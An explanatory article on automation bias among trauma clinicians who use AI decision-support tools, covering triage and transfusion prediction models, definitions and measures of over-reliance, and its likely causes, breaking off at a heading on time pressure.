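# Automation bias among trauma clinicians who use AI decision support

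## How trauma teams make decisions and where AI advises them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The term is now used in trauma care, the emergency treatment of severe physical injury, because researchers have built many artificial intelligence (AI) tools that advise clinicians on which patients are bleeding, need an operation or are about to get worse. These clinicians work fast on patients they have never met and have little time to check the advice.

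Injury kills nearly 6 million people a year and is the leading cause of death worldwide between the ages of 18 and 39, according to Peng, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning for hemorrhagic trauma care*. Bleeding causes most of the deaths in that age group, and about half of those happen before the patient reaches a hospital. Trauma surgeons constantly work with incomplete data as they sort patients, resuscitate them (keep them alive with urgent treatment until the damage can be repaired) and operate on them, according to Park and Chowdhry in *Machine-Learning Applied to Acute Care Surgery*.

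### At the roadside

An ambulance crew might reach a 30-year-old motorcyclist who has hit a car. He is pale and confused, and his pelvis is unstable. His spleen is also bleeding into his abdomen, but nobody knows that yet. While treating him, the crew has to judge whether the scene is safe, how he was injured, how bad the injury is, what care he needs and how long the drive to each hospital would take. The nearest hospital may be the wrong choice, because a more distant trauma center may have the surgeons and blood he needs. Crews often choose wrong. *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage*, which presents a triage model for use on the scene, cites a high proportion of patients taken to hospitals whose resources do not match their needs.

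Before the patient reaches the hospital, the crew knows more than anyone else, and the hospital knows only what the crew passes on. Hunter, Perry, Salehi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Science fiction or clinical reality* that this arrangement depends on the crew making the call and the receiving physician understanding it. The crew chooses the hospital, and prehospital triage tools advise on that choice.

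Most of these tools are prediction models, which are formulas that estimate the probability of an event, such as a transfusion, from a new patient's measurements. The formulas are fitted to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

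The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model with an AUC of 0.9 can still overstate every patient's risk, and a team cannot tell from the AUC what score should prompt action.

Millarch, Folke, Rudolph and colleagues (2025), in *Prehospital triage of trauma patients*, used the records of 4,578 patients in Denmark to train and test a model that predicts who will need major surgery within 12 hours of reaching hospital. The inputs were age, sex, clinical scores for airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, and readings of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 5, 10 and 20 minutes of the crew's contact with the patient. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86 for any major surgery. It was highest for brain surgery (0.90 to 0.95) and lower for abdominal surgery (0.77 to 0.84), which the motorcyclist needs. The test set was a held-out tenth of the same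 data, about 460 patients, so these figures do not show how well the model would work in another country's ambulances.

Other triage models differ mainly in how much data the crew must enter. In their review, Hunter and colleagues found AUCs of 0.71 to 0.88 for models with a few inputs, mostly vital signs, and 0.82 to 0.912 for models that also used inputs such as laboratory values and the type of injury. They doubt that the gain always justifies the extra data entry. One model they reviewed reached 0.89 using the patient's age and measurements that a wearable sensor could collect. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a review by Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), describes a model that Weidman and colleagues trained on continuous monitor waveforms from 2,809 trauma patients. They designed it to predict, up to 15 minutes ahead, the need for a life-saving intervention (an urgent treatment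 such as transfusion, intubation, chest decompression or emergency surgery).

All of these models produce a probability. A designer can also fix a threshold in advance and show the crew only an alert. *Development and validation of a pre-hospital “Red Flag” alert* describes a rule of this kind for patients with blunt injuries, built on five findings:

- a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) of 1 or more
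- a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg or less
- a hemoglobin of 13 g/dl or less
- an unstable pelvis
- intubation before arrival

The rule outputs yes or no, and a yes is meant to start the hospital's bleeding response before the ambulance arrives. The motorcyclist has a shock index of 1.3 (a heart rate of 125 divided by a systolic pressure of 95), and his pelvic injury is a second finding. The rule comes from logistic regression, which Hunter and colleagues class among the simplest forms of machine learning, and any doctor can see why it returned a yes. It is much harder to see why a neural network gave its answer, because its layers of equations don't give the user a comparable list of reasons.

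### In the resuscitation room

Clinicians often call the first hour after injury the golden hour, a phrase that Dumas, Fitzgerald and Villarreal use in their review of AI in the trauma bay. If the crew reaches the patient ten minutes after the crash and delivers him twenty-five minutes later, twenty-five minutes of that hour remain. In that time the team has to hear the crew's report, examine him, find the bleeding, start a transfusion and decide whether he goes to the scanner or straight to surgery.

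The trauma team leader directs the resuscitation and makes or confirms its main decisions, but usually does not examine the patient. Other team members do that and call out what they find. The leader therefore relies on their reports, the prehospital crew's account and the monitor.

The team begins with the primary survey, a fixed sequence of checks that starts with the threats that kill fastest. They check whether the motorcyclist's airway is open, whether air is moving on both sides of his chest, whether he is bleeding or in shock, and how conscious he is. They treat each threat before moving to the next check, and start the sequence again if he gets worse. The survey takes only minutes and leaves some questions open. His confusion, for example, could come from blood loss or from a brain injury, which call for different specialists.

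Clinicians use an ultrasound examination called FAST (Focused Assessment with Sonography in Trauma) to look for free fluid, in practice blood, in the abdomen and around the heart. Its sensitivity in the studies that Hunter and colleagues cite ranges from 28% to 100%, so a clear scan cannot rule out a bleeding spleen. Several groups have trained models to classify whether an ultrasound image shows fluid and whether it is good enough to read. Bignami and colleagues summarize a study in which Levy and colleagues reached 94% accuracy for fluid and 97% for image adequacy. The 6,650 images came from only 109 trauma cases, which is a small base for a claim about patients in general.

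### The decision to give blood

If the team leader thinks the motorcyclist is bleeding heavily, the next step is to activate the massive transfusion protocol, a standing arrangement for the blood bank to send blood products in bulk. According to *Early Prediction of Massive Transfusion for Patients With Traumatic Hemorrhage*, activating it too often wastes scarce blood and the blood bank's time, while activating it late for a patient with hidden bleeding raises the risk of death. The same paper reports that clinical impression alone misidentifies up to 30% of patients. This error rate explains why so many models focus on bleeding.

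One of the largest models for predicting which trauma patients need a transfusion before reaching hospital appeared in January 2026. Its developers trained it on registry data from more than 360,000 patients in the United States and tested it on more than 54,000 in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland and Switzerland, according to AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026). It uses vital signs, the pattern and mechanism of injury, and whether the patient was taking anti-clotting drugs, which a crew may not know if the patient is confused. Among the patients outside the United States, its AUC was about 0.87, better than that of the shock index alone.

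The developers raise a problem with interpreting the score. A registry records who received blood, which reflects the clinicians' judgment and habits. A high score therefore means that past doctors would probably have transfused a similar patient. Usually such patients were bleeding dangerously, but where doctors transfused too freely or too late, the model has learned those patterns too.

Existing models also frequently overlook how clinical data change over time, according to the scoping review *Machine learning to predict haemorrhage after injury*. Whether a patient's blood pressure is rising or falling matters more than its value on arrival, and a score from ten minutes ago may no longer describe the patient's condition.

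Related models predict trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of blood clotting that follows severe injury and worsens bleeding. Marsden and colleagues (2025) compared one such system with expert clinicians before patients reached hospital. BMJ's *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (2025) reports that the system performed well compared with the clinicians.

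A leader given a probability of 70% must still decide what to do. Some tools also give a recommendation, which names the action to take or withhold. Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use*, trained decision trees that "prescribe" REBOA, in which a doctor threads a balloon into the aorta and inflates it to stop blood flow to the injured region below. They used a national database of patients with blunt injuries in hemorrhagic shock from 2010 to 2019, and the trees assign or withhold the balloon based on survival rates. REBOA is controversial among trauma surgeons, so a recommendation about it, unlike a bleeding score, favors one side of a dispute on which the leader may have a view.

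An information synthesis display gathers and highlights the patient's findings without recommending an action. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed both this type of display and a type that recommends an action, to support decisions about transfusion and brain surgery during the resuscitation of injured children. Critics of over-reliance worry most about recommendations, but when the researchers asked 19 physicians beforehand what a system should show, most wanted the recommended intervention, the probability that the child would need it and the patient data behind the model.

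### Scanner, operating room and intensive care

Once the immediate threats are under control, the team begins the secondary survey. They examine the patient from head to toe and ask him, the crew or his family about medicines and past illness. If he stays unstable, the survey has to wait, and he goes to the operating room based on the ultrasound and the primary survey. If a transfusion raises his blood pressure, he goes to CT, and for a while the radiologist knows more about his injuries than the team treating him. The surgeon and the team leader then decide whether to operate, usually based on the radiologist's first reading of the scan.

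AI has come furthest in medical imaging. *Artificial intelligence to improve patient care in emergency medicine* describes head-CT systems such as Aidoc, which has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. These systems flag scans that may show bleeding inside the skull so that a radiologist reads them sooner. ASIST-TBI, a model covered in the same review, estimates from the CT whether the patient will need urgent brain surgery, with an AUC of about 0.89. Hunter and colleagues describe another model that calculates the volume of blood in the pelvis, which is slow to do by hand, and predicts about as well as the radiologists' own measurements (AUC 0.81 against 0.80).

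After surgery the motorcyclist goes to intensive care, where he could start to bleed again without anyone noticing. Clinicians there work at a slower pace and have fuller records. *The Clinical Application of Machine Learning-Based Models for Early Prediction of Hemorrhage* presents a model that warns of bleeding within the next 6 hours. It relies mainly on changes in hemoglobin and hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), but also uses heart rate and shock index. Its AUC was 0.816. At the chosen threshold, it warned of bleeding in 71.3% of the patients who bled and gave no warning for 75.9% of those who did not, and 73.8% of its warnings were right.

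Those three percentages are consistent only if about half of the patients in the validation set bled. On a ward where one patient in ten bleeds, roughly three in four warnings would be false at the same sensitivity and specificity. The AUC would not change, so clinicians have good reason to ask about more than the AUC before trusting an alarm.

### How far the tools are in use

Bignami and colleagues conclude that most AI systems for trauma care remain at the proof-of-concept stage, with little external validation (testing on patients from places that did not supply the training data). Part of this conclusion rests on a 2023 article by Chenais and colleagues, which is old for this field, but newer sources agree. *Improving Acute Care Surgery with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes many applications as investigational, and the developers of the large transfusion model say it is not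 yet ready for deployment, even though it has passed external validation, which most of its rivals have not undergone.

ShockMatrix, a French model for predicting major bleeding, is closer to bedside use than most such models. BiotechHunter's *Prospective Validation of the SHOCKMATRIX Hemorrhage Predictive Model*, a copy of the trial's register entry, lists 1,584 participants, eight sites, including university hospitals in Toulouse, Grenoble and Lille, and a completion date of June 2024. The observational study compared the model's predictions with those of clinicians, according to BIDMC's *Comparison of machine learning and human prediction to identify trauma patients* (2026). Two of the investigators, Gauss and Bouzat, also wrote *Integrating human expertise and machine intelligence for real-time trauma decision-making* (2025).

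As of 2026, approved software already flags head scans, but approval does not show how many trauma centers use it. Tools that would advise a team leader on blood or surgery during resuscitation are mostly still in research. Few hospitals therefore offer a chance to observe a trauma team over-relying on a bleeding score in ordinary practice, so evidence has to come largely from simulations and other branches of medicine.

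### The warning

Gauss and colleagues raised the concern in a 2023 review, *Current knowledge and availability of machine learning across the spectrum of trauma science*. As Bignami and colleagues report it, clinicians may rely too heavily on algorithmic output, which could compromise their independent judgment and situational awareness. Independent judgment is a clinician's own assessment, based on the patient's findings rather than the system's output. A team leader loses some of it by dropping a suspicion of pelvic bleeding because the system gives a low bleeding score. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A leader who is watching the score and misses a fall in blood pressure has lost some of that awareness.

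Tobias Gauss is also one of the ShockMatrix investigators, so the warning comes from someone who works on such tools and wants them to succeed. Bignami and colleagues list it among the ethical risks of AI, alongside dependence on the algorithm and loss of critical judgment, but they cite no experiment, error count or clinical case from the 2023 review to support it. As they present it, the warning is an expert opinion about what could happen.

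## What counts as automation bias and what does not

The warning about trauma AI borrows the term "automation bias" from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people behave when cockpit computers calculate routes and diagnose faults for them. *Automation bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes pilots who use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These pilots use the computer's message as a mental shortcut instead of reading the instruments and working out what they mean.

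This definition covers both failing to look for evidence and failing to weigh evidence already found. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital case with two errors. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system instead of Dilantin, a seizure drug with a similar name. A nurse then noticed that the display on the drug cabinet did not match the handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but she trusted the display.

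Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) brought the term into medicine with *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care. They define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation and note that research on clinical decision support often overlooks the new errors these systems can introduce. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) found no earlier systematic review of the subject in any field.

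The word "over-rely" in the medical definition implies that some amount of reliance is correct, so one has to know how good the system is before calling anyone biased. Under Mosier and Skitka's aviation definition, one only has to know what the person did with the evidence.

### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

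The motorcyclist with the unstable pelvis and the bleeding spleen could be harmed by a commission error or an omission error. Suppose a tool predicts that he is unlikely to need surgery and recommends a CT scan. If the team follows the recommendation although his blood pressure is falling on the monitor, it makes a commission error, and he loses more blood at the scanner. Suppose instead that someone types his heart rate as 75 when it is 125 and leaves the pelvis field blank, so no alert for major bleeding appears. The team leader makes an omission error if they have heard about the pelvis and can see the real heart rate but don't call for blood because there is no alert.

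In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka measured both kinds of error. In the first study, 80 undergraduates flew a computer-simulated flight. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges, and they had to press a button in response to each of 100 events. For half of the students, an automated aid announced the events and indicated which button to press, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

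Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events, so ordinary inattention explains very little of the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen.

Skitka's participants were undergraduates pressing buttons, not clinicians treating trauma patients, but the larger difference is that their instruments were always right. Skitka could therefore call a response wrong when it contradicted the instruments. A trauma team has no instrument that reliable. Even ultrasound can miss a bleeding spleen, so a leader who believes a high bleeding score over a clear scan may be weighing the evidence well.

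### Complacency, anchoring, ordinary error and justified trust

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because one assumes it works. A leader who stops asking whether the bleeding score includes the latest blood pressure is complacent, even if every score is right. Automation bias concerns how the clinician uses the output. The nurse in the drug mix-up compared the cabinet with the record, so she was not complacent, but she still gave the machine too much weight.

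Automation bias and complacency are harder to separate when the error is an omission. Researchers often measure complacency as poorer detection of faults with automation than without it, and Skitka's comparison of missed events also fits that description. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers separate the two because different habits of thought and different situations produce them, while others attribute both to the same lapses of attention and judgment. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably, which is convenient for a review but hides a practical difference, because a reminder to check would help a complacent leader but would not have helped that nurse.

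Anchoring means staying too close to the first estimate one sees or hears, whether it comes from a person or a machine. If the ambulance crew radios ahead that a motorcyclist has "just a leg injury", the trauma team leader may keep believing this after the patient's blood pressure drops. A machine's score can also be an anchor. Suppose a leader who would have put the chance of major bleeding at 60% first sees a score of 10% and settles on 30%. She has used her own findings but has not adjusted far enough from the score. In the clearest cases of automation bias, the clinician accepts the 10% without forming an estimate of her own. To distinguish the two in an experiment, a researcher could present the 10% to some clinicians as a computer's estimate and to others as a colleague's. If both groups shift equally towards it, anchoring or general deference to advice is enough to explain the result.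 If the computer group shifts more, the fact that the estimate came from a machine matters.

Most diagnostic errors have nothing to do with automation bias. Clinicians miss injuries because the signs are faint, the patient cannot speak or the scan is poor, and they would miss many of the same injuries with decision support. An error is evidence of automation bias only if the system's output, or the lack of an alert, contributed to it. A case report can rarely show this, because nobody knows what the same team would have done without the tool.

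Trust in a good tool is not automation bias either. Romeo and Conti describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can do. People can also show the bias without fully trusting a tool. In Skitka's study, the students who used the aid guessed on average that it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still made errors by relying on it. A clinician who says she doesn't much trust the software may therefore still rely on it too heavily.

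### Four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow or reject it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, which Goddard calls an error of dismissal. It is common in hospitals. She notes that clinicians routinely switch off or ignore alarms on monitoring devices because an alarm's content does not suit the patient or the noise interrupts their work.

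Identifying automation bias requires judging whether the advice was right, which is difficult for the many trauma tools that give a probability instead of a recommendation. A surgeon can judge a recommendation to operate after seeing the spleen. But one patient's outcome can't show whether a 30% probability of major bleeding was right, because about three in ten patients with that score should bleed if the model is sound. Researchers must therefore choose a threshold above which the score counts as advice to act, and a different threshold would change how some cases are classified.

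### Measuring the bias

The usual measure of automation bias is the share of initially correct judgments that a clinician changes after seeing wrong advice. In an invented example, a clinician decides whether each of 100 patients needs a massive transfusion. On her own, she is right in 70 cases. The AI tool is right in 80, and their errors are independent, meaning that the tool is equally likely to be wrong whether she is right or wrong.

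| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Clinician is wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

The clinician then reads the AI's advice and can change her mind. The advice is wrong in 14 of the cases she first judged correctly, and she switches to the wrong answer in 2 of them. It is right in 24 of the cases she first judged wrongly, and she corrects 12 of them. Her correct judgments rise from 70 to 80 (70 − 2 + 12), even though the 2 new errors are automation bias.

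On the usual measure, her rate of automation bias is 2 out of 14, or 14%. The same two errors are 10% of the 20 cases in which the tool was wrong, and 2% of all 100 decisions. The last figure is useful to a manager who wants to know how often the tool does damage on a ward. It is a poor measure of how easily bad advice sways the clinician, because it also depends on how often the advice is bad. If the developers improved the tool until it was right in 95 cases, she would start with a correct judgment in an average of only 3.5 of the five cases where it was wrong. If she still abandoned one in seven of those judgments, the rate over all decisions would drop to 0.5%, although she would be as easy to mislead as before.

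The results of Goddard's own experiment are percentages of all decisions, including those where the advice was right. Twenty-six general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, saw a computer's advice and could then change what they had prescribed. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases. Accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases and a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2%.

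That 5.2% is about 27 cases, but the advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If the doctors were right at first in about half of those, as they were overall, they got wrong advice after about 79 correct judgments. If wrong advice also accounts for all 27 reversals, it overturned about a third of those correct judgments. This is a rough estimate that depends on both assumptions, but it shows how much the rate depends on the choice of denominator.

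Secondary accounts often omit what a percentage is a share of. PSQH, citing Goddard and colleagues' review, reports that clinicians gave up correct decisions for erroneous advice "between 6% to 11% of the time". It is unclear from this whether the figure is a share of all decisions or only of those in which the clinician was initially right and the advice was wrong.

Other experiments report accuracy on the cases with wrong advice, and their results look much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Right suggestions probably helped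 the readers, so the drop overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no suggestion. Comparing these percentages with Goddard's 5.2% can't show that radiologists are more susceptible to wrong advice than general practitioners, because the studies measure different things.

The usual measure of automation bias requires clinicians to record a first judgment before they see the advice. In a resuscitation, this may not be possible because the score may be on the screen before the team leader has seen the patient. Researchers can still compare teams that have the tool with teams that do not, as Skitka did with her students. They can then estimate how many extra errors a group makes, but usually cannot tell which clinician would have been right without help.

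### Hard cases

Suppose a leader orders blood because the tool recommends it, without looking at the patient's findings, and the tool is right. This is automation bias under Mosier and Skitka's definition, because the output replaced the search for evidence. Goddard's glossary is consistent with this, since it defines the bias as a habit of accepting computer output as a shortcut and requires the advice to be wrong only for an automation bias error. The table of four outcomes classifies the same decision as appropriate reliance, because it records only what the leader did and whether the advice was right. The usual measure also misses the case. A hospital with an accurate tool could therefore have a lot of automation bias that would not appear in its error figures until the tool gave wrong advice.

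A clinician who follows wrong advice after a reasonable check is not showing automation bias. For example, a young woman has fallen from a horse, and the tool gives her a low probability of bleeding. The trauma team leader examines her abdomen, repeats the ultrasound, checks the trend in her blood pressure and finds nothing, so he decides to observe her. An hour later she collapses from a torn spleen. He followed wrong advice, but he did not let it replace his own assessment, so this is an ordinary diagnostic error.

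Not every definition gives that answer. Goddard's glossary counts any incorrect advice that someone "erroneously followed" as a commission error, which could include him. Skitka's definition excludes him because it requires that the person skipped verification or acted against contrary indications. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses a narrower definition, counting only clinicians who already have contradictory information. That includes the nurse at the drug cabinet but leaves out a leader who never looked at the monitor, which seems too lenient, whereas Skitka's definition includes both.

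Some clinicians who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone, as in six cases in the invented example. The usual measure leaves these cases out because the clinician had no correct judgment to abandon. Counting every wrong recommendation that a clinician followed would include them and give 8 cases instead of 2. Leaving them out is the better choice, but it may miss some of the tool's influence. A clinician who is wrong at first sometimes notices the mistake a few minutes later. If she stops looking because the tool's advice matches her answer, she loses that chance to correct herself, and a study that records one answer before the advice and one after it won't detect the loss.

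Trusting a system when it gives no alert is the hardest case to classify. The absence of an alert may mean that the model calculated a low risk, that somebody forgot to enter the hemoglobin or that the sensor fell off. Assuming that the risk is low is automation bias if the team leader's own findings point to bleeding. If he has no such findings and the system rarely misses a case, waiting for the alarm is reasonable, since teams install alarms to avoid having to watch the numbers constantly. Few systems are that reliable, and the intensive-care bleeding model missed nearly three in ten of the patients who bled.

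An error that follows false reassurance can be classified as either commission or omission. If the screen shows "low risk" and the leader withholds blood from a bleeding patient, he has acted on wrong advice, which is a commission error. Goddard's glossary, however, lists false negative advice under omission, so two studies could classify the same mistake differently. Such messages deserve attention under either label because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the bias may be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

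### Is "bias" the right word?

"Bias" suggests a fault, but a clinician who defers to a tool that is usually better than she is may not be at fault. In the invented example, she is right 70 times alone, while a clinician who always copied the tool would be right 80 times. The copier would let wrong advice overturn all 14 correct judgments, a rate of 100% and the worst possible score on the usual measure. Yet she would be as accurate as the clinician who let wrong advice overturn only two. A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad should always copy the tool, because following it half the time at random would make her right only 75 times on average. When checking the output would take minutes that matter, accepting it may be the sensible policy.

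Skitka's study of students gives this view some support. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on those where it failed.

The students, however, could have had the gain without most of the loss, because a glance at the gauges would have exposed each failure. Their mistakes also consistently followed what the aid announced or left out, and psychologists usually call that kind of consistent tendency a bias. The clinician in the example could also have done better. If she had kept all 14 correct judgments and accepted all 24 corrections, she would have been right 94 times. Real clinicians and tools would have less to gain from each other, because their errors overlap on patients who are hard for both, such as those with hidden bleeding.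 But a leader sometimes knows the fact that settles the matter, and the tool's average accuracy is no reason to ignore it. For example, a patient who takes beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, can bleed heavily without a racing pulse, so a score that relies on heart rate may come out too low.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the 12 corrections spared patients a transfusion they didn't need, and the 2 overturned judgments left bleeding patients without blood. The patients may be worse off overall even though accuracy has gone up by ten points.

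The term "automation bias" therefore fits best when a clinician skips a quick, informative check, such as looking up at the monitor. A CT scan takes minutes that an unstable patient may not have. A trauma team leader who acts on the AI's score without a scan has made a judgment about time, and it may be a good one.

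## How over-reliance arises under time pressure

Checking an AI output takes time and attention that a trauma team leader also needs for the patient, so the effort of checking is one likely cause of over-reliance. Other likely causes are divided attention, trust learned from a run of correct outputs, inexperience and the apparent precision of a number. In experiments with time limits, the effect of pressure on over-reliance depended partly on whether people saw the advice before or after they made up their own minds. This complicates the common claim that pressure makes over-reliance worse whatever its cause. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, warns of overload in emergencies but takes its typical examples from aviation.

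### The effort of checking

Researchers who study how people work with machines generally believed that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined whether that was true and whether the difficulty of checking an output also mattered. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while working with automation. Participants had to be able to do the task by hand and check whether the automation was right. Of the 890 papers found, 40 met the criteria, including six in health care. For each task, they noted whether participants were multitasking and rated how complex it was to verify the automation.

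Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, so multitasking is not necessary for the bias. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's output was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera conclude that the bias is associated with cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands, and suggest that prevention might focus on reducing that load.

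The review can't show that difficult checking causes automation bias, because the studies it compares also differed in other ways. Lyell and Coiera call the literature fragmented and note that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

If an AI tool draws a box around a possible fracture on the motorcyclist's pelvic X-ray, the team leader can look inside the box and confirm a visible fracture within seconds, so the review gives little reason to expect over-reliance. A missing box is much harder to check, because someone has to read the whole image. People interviewed for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM* warned that staff may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk, particularly under pressure.

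Now suppose another tool gives the patient a 20% probability of needing a massive transfusion. The team leader can't look up whether that estimate is right. She can check the inputs, and would quickly spot a heart rate of 75 that should be 125. She can also compare the estimate with her own impression, but if they disagree, she still doesn't know which is wrong. What happens to the patient may show her, but only after she has decided about the blood.

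If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies here, clinicians are more likely to over-rely on the probability than on the box. Applying it here goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since they included only tasks in which participants could verify the automation.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, directly measured how much participants checked drug references while prescribing medicines on a computer, with and without alerts. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when they had incorrect decision support than when they had none. When the support was wrong, those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. Participants chose how much to check, so more careful people may have both checked more and made fewer errors. But the alerts themselves reduced checking, which is the first step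 in the proposed explanation for over-reliance.

### Divided attention

A team leader listening to the crew's report while directing several people may not think to check whether the bleeding score is up to date. This is called complacency, and there is fairly good evidence that divided attention contributes to it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they have many concurrent tasks, the system has generally been reliable and their shift is ending. All three conditions could apply to a trauma team near the end of a night shift.

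There is less evidence that divided attention causes people to act on wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither interruptions nor more complex prescribing tasks made any difference to automation bias errors, although the researchers had expected them to. Commission error rates were 52% to 66% across the conditions, so interruptions could still have raised them.

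The result also fits poorly with Lyell and Coiera's conclusion about cognitive load, since complex tasks and interruptions should both increase it. But an interruption only roughly approximates the demands of a resuscitation. An interrupted prescriber can return to the prescription, while a team leader may have to listen to a report on the airway and decide about giving blood in the same half minute.

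### Trust learned from correct outputs

People who see a system get things right come to expect it to be right again. In a doctoral thesis based partly on experiments with lay users, Zhang found that these users were particularly prone to over-rely on AI recommendations after repeated interactions with the system and when decisions were hard.

It is sensible for clinicians to learn to trust a tool that works, but trauma care makes it hard to learn how far to trust it. Suppose a trauma team leader has seen a tool call ten patients low risk, and none of them bled heavily. If one patient in ten bleeds heavily, a useless tool that calls everyone low risk would also be right about all ten patients about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The leader has therefore learned little about how the tool performs when a patient is bleeding heavily, which is when she most needs it to be right.

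Treatment also hides some errors. If the tool recommends blood, the team gives it and the patient survives, nobody can be sure the blood was needed. The leader may still count the case as another success for the tool, which could make trust grow faster than the evidence for it. This explanation is an inference from how trauma care works, and Zhang's experiments used simple tasks.

### Inexperience

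Inexperienced doctors have less knowledge to help them recognize a wrong output. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a study in which physicians and radiologists received advice on chest X-rays. The physicians, who were generally less experienced at reading them, trusted AI advice more than the radiologists did and could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. The researchers thought the advice led the physicians to check whether a suggested diagnosis was correct instead of searching for the original evidence.

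*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that also provides evidence on experience. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

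*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis using data from the same 28 experts, so the agreement between the two papers is not a replication.

The 2026 analysis scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a total difference of 0.18 between experts with less than 5 years and those with more than 15. But only two of the 28 experts had less than 5 years of experience, so the result is weak evidence about beginners.

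Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. But those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the AI made them surer of their answers.

In a resuscitation, a new team leader might not realize that a low bleeding score is implausible for a patient with an unstable pelvis. A junior doctor who does realize it may still hesitate to contradict the system. A senior doctor who gives the system's advice less weight, however, may also reject it when it is right.

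### The apparent precision of a number

A bleeding probability of 37% looks like a measurement, but the figure doesn't show how uncertain it is. If the crew had recorded a slightly different blood pressure, the same patient might have scored 31% or 44%. A leader who sees only "37%" may anchor on it more than she would on "moderate risk" or "between 25% and 50%".

The pathology experiment provides the nearest evidence, because the AI gave its advice as a single percentage. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula in which the final estimate was roughly a weighted average of two numbers:

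final estimate ≈ 0.55 × the expert's own estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate

The experts therefore gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own earlier judgment. This anchoring was not necessarily a mistake, because Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. It is more worrying that the experts still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was less accurate than their own.

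These results show that experts respond to a number, but every expert saw an exact percentage, so the results can't show whether its precision matters. To test this, researchers would have to give some clinicians the exact figure and others a range or a verbal category, then compare how much each group's judgments changed.

### Does time pressure make it worse?

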